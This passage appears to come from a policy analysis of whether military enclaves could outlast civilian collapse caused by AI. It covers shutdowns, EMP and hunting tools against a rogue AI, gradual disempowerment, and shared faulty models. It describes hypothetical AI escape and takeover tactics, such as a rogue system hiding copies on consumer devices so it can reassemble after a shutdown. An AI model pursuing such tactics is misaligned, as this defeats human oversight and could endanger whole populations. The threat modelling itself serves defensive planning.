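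A lower threshold also makes an unnecessary shutdown more likely. Gruetzemacher wants very confident verification before any Class 2 measure, but his framework does not cover how to verify. Enclaves would make an unnecessary shutdown easier to survive, but they might also make one more likely.

### Three options against a rogue AI

In a 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer considers what could stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Gruetzemacher summarises the study as examining three options: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Enclaves would affect each differently.

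The specialised tools would hunt the rogue system or crowd it out by using up the computing resources it needs. A government would want to build and store them somewhere the rogue system had not reached, and a separated military network is an obvious candidate. But Gruetzemacher warns that a hunting tool would probably need to be about as unconstrained as its target, which would give the government a second AI system to worry about. Vermeer himself is unsure whether the crowding-out tool could compete with the rogue system.

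Vermeer considers a complete global internet shutdown particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher thinks a partial one could still disrupt a rogue system, though copies would probably survive somewhere. A shutdown would also put military networks at some risk, since much of their traffic runs on commercial cables. Before ordering one, officials would need to know which lines carried orders to their own forces. They would also need a way to coordinate utilities and network operators once ordinary telephones stopped working, and military radios could help.

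An electromagnetic pulse is the only option against which an enclave's shielding would matter, but it is also the least attractive. One explosion could affect countries that had not agreed to it, and a nuclear-armed rival might take it for the start of a war. The pulse might also fail, because if a closed metal building can protect a relay, it may also protect some of the servers the pulse was meant to disable.

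### Where enclaves fall short

Planners built the most durable enclaves to retaliate against other states. In 2013 the Defense Science Board thought deterrence would remain viable only because the most capable attackers were a few states with a great deal to lose and the United States could work out who was behind a very large attack. A rogue AI might have no capital city, army or population, and could be running partly on computers inside the country it was attacking, in which case a submarine's missiles would have no obvious target.

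Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about deterring AI. He argues that a system would find a takeover harder to plan, and might not try, if it knew that people could cut its power and survive the consequences. This assumes that the system weighs its chances roughly as a cautious human enemy would, and there is little evidence for that. The deterrent would also be the shutdown rather than missiles. Military forces would mainly protect the country while the power was off.

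Enclaves are also far too small to replace a civilian economy. Spain's emergency unit helped only about one in 8,400 of the people affected by the Iberian blackout. Most people needed no help in such a short blackout, but that would change within a week. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops for some 340 million people, or roughly one for every 260. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the army would lack the means to reach the goal, however well its chain of command worked.

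A surviving army could also create a political problem. If the armed forces had the only working radios, fuel and transport, civilian leaders would depend on them for almost everything. People would still be in control, but perhaps not those whom voters had chosen. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserved continuity of government, and would consider it inadequate if it concentrated power. Housing elected leaders and courts in the enclaves alongside commanders would reduce this risk.

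The objection that stocks are limited matters most when the government itself has ordered the shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that power and networks should stay off until the AI system is gone, because it could otherwise start again. The system might have hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, ready to reassemble when the networks returned. He thinks the only certain remedy is to leave some measures in place indefinitely. If the search took six months, almost every force in the table would run short of something before it ended, and the government might have to restore supply before it knew this was safe.

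Gruetzemacher suggests that restoring power while leaving networks disconnected might still contain the system. Refineries, water plants and repair depots could then restart, at least where staff still knew how to run them by hand. The enclaves would need to last only until this first stage, not until the end of the search.

Shared models are a separate weakness. If the rogue system were a version of a model already installed on secret networks, commanders would have to decide on the first day whether to trust their own copy. Switching it off would be sensible, but would leave them without it when they had the most work to do.

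### Losing control without an alarm

The hardest case for enclaves is one in which nothing visibly fails. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and others, describes how people could lose control of their civilisation through many small AI-driven changes. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives in economies, culture and states could each pull those systems away from what people want. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

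Gruetzemacher calls a similar process "slow capture". Over several years, organisations come to depend on AI, their staff forget how to do the work, and oversight weakens. He classifies this as accidental loss of control, for which he generally recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. But a circuit breaker trips only when something suddenly crosses a threshold, and slow capture may never do that because each month looks much like the last.

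Enclaves have the same problem. A base's generators start when the grid's voltage drops, but no instrument measures how much influence people still have over a government. If people lost that influence, the grid would stay up, fuel would keep arriving, and the submarines would patrol on schedule.

Military obedience would not help either, because armed forces get their budgets and orders from the state. If officials came to approve whatever their AI systems recommended, a disciplined army would carry out those recommendations. Negative control would not prevent this, because every order would be authorised.

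The argument also has limits, because gradual disempowerment is a forecast and an army might resist it better than a company would. Armies have ranks, drills and a tradition of practising for equipment failure. Kulveit and his co-authors propose estimating how far disempowerment has gone. A military estimate could be based on how often officers changed or rejected an AI recommendation, and whether they were right to do so. A rate that fell towards zero might mean that the advice had improved or that officers had stopped checking it. Planting a few deliberate errors in the recommendations would help distinguish between these explanations.

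### Each argument against each failure

Most of these arguments hold for some failures and not for others:

| Argument | AI services stop | Grid and networks down for months | Civilian AI acts against its operators | Shared faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *For:* forces outlast civilian supply | True but hardly needed | Strong for submarines, weak for armies overseas | Holds if bases disconnect in time | Irrelevant, since supply continues |
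| *For:* people still command the forces | Holds | Holds while links and staff last | Likely at sea, uncertain elsewhere | Doubtful where the model shapes advice |
| *For:* government can risk a shutdown | Not needed | Applies if the shutdown caused the collapse | Strong | Helps only with the civilian copies |
| *Against:* enclaves cannot run an economy | Weak, since civilians can cope | Strong | Strong after a shutdown | Moderate |
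| *Against:* stocks run out | Irrelevant | Strong after weeks or months | Strong if the search is long | Irrelevant |
| *Against:* shared models fail together | Weak, since installed copies keep running | Weak | Strong if the military uses the same model | Strong |
| *Against:* gradual loss triggers no alarm | Weak, since users notice | Weak, since everyone notices | Strong if the system is patient | Strong if the fault is subtle |

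Enclaves do best in the first two columns, but a mere stoppage of services poses very little threat to the armed forces. Enclaves are therefore mainly useful in a long collapse of power and networks. That may be the least specific to AI of the four risks, since a war or a solar storm could also cause such a collapse.

Hostile civilian AI is the most evenly balanced case. A shutdown is a valuable option here, but it is reasonably safe only if there is a force that can manage without civilian supply. This case also exposes the enclaves' worst-understood weakness, their software. Ordinary stocks and shielding offer almost no protection against a shared faulty model. Different software helps, as do people who can do the work without software.

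### Failing first and failing worst

All these arguments concern whether military failure follows civilian failure. Which of the two comes first is a separate matter. Let T be the time at which civilian systems fail for good, E the endurance of a military capability, and S the time at which the armed forces would lose that capability through their own AI or some other internal fault. The capability then ends at

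min(T + E, S).

Larger stocks increase E and so delay the first of these dates. They do not affect S, and the armed forces fail first only if S is earlier than T, so larger stocks cannot change which sector fails first. If anything, good enclaves make the civilian side more likely to fail well before the military one. They weaken a different part of the claim, that the armed forces must then follow.

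Fast adoption of AI by the armed forces could reverse the order, as could a fault that shows up in military work before civilian work. Stix and colleagues list military use alongside critical infrastructure and AI research as high-stakes settings, and they recommend checking how a failure might spread between connected systems. A failure could spread from the military to civilian systems. The US Space Force runs GPS, and telephone networks, power companies and banks around the world use its signals to keep time. If the Space Force lost control of those satellites, civilian systems would have to rely on their reserves.

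The first failure is not necessarily the worse one. In 2013, the Defense Science Board expected basic services to be down for months or years after a cyberattack that destroyed pumps, generators and control systems. Many people could die, but some of the damage would build up slowly enough for governments and other countries to respond.

The harm from military failures varies much more. If a submarine lost contact for a month and nobody attacked, the failure of positive control might harm no one. A failure of negative control could be catastrophic within an hour, even if every civilian system worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a civilian collapse had a 1% chance and would kill ten million people, while an unintended nuclear war had a 0.1% chance and would kill 100 million. Each would have 100,000 expected deaths, although the collapse was ten times as likely.

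Governments therefore cannot set priorities just by asking which sector will probably fail first. More diesel would help a missile base through a long blackout, but it would not stop a false warning from reaching the president.
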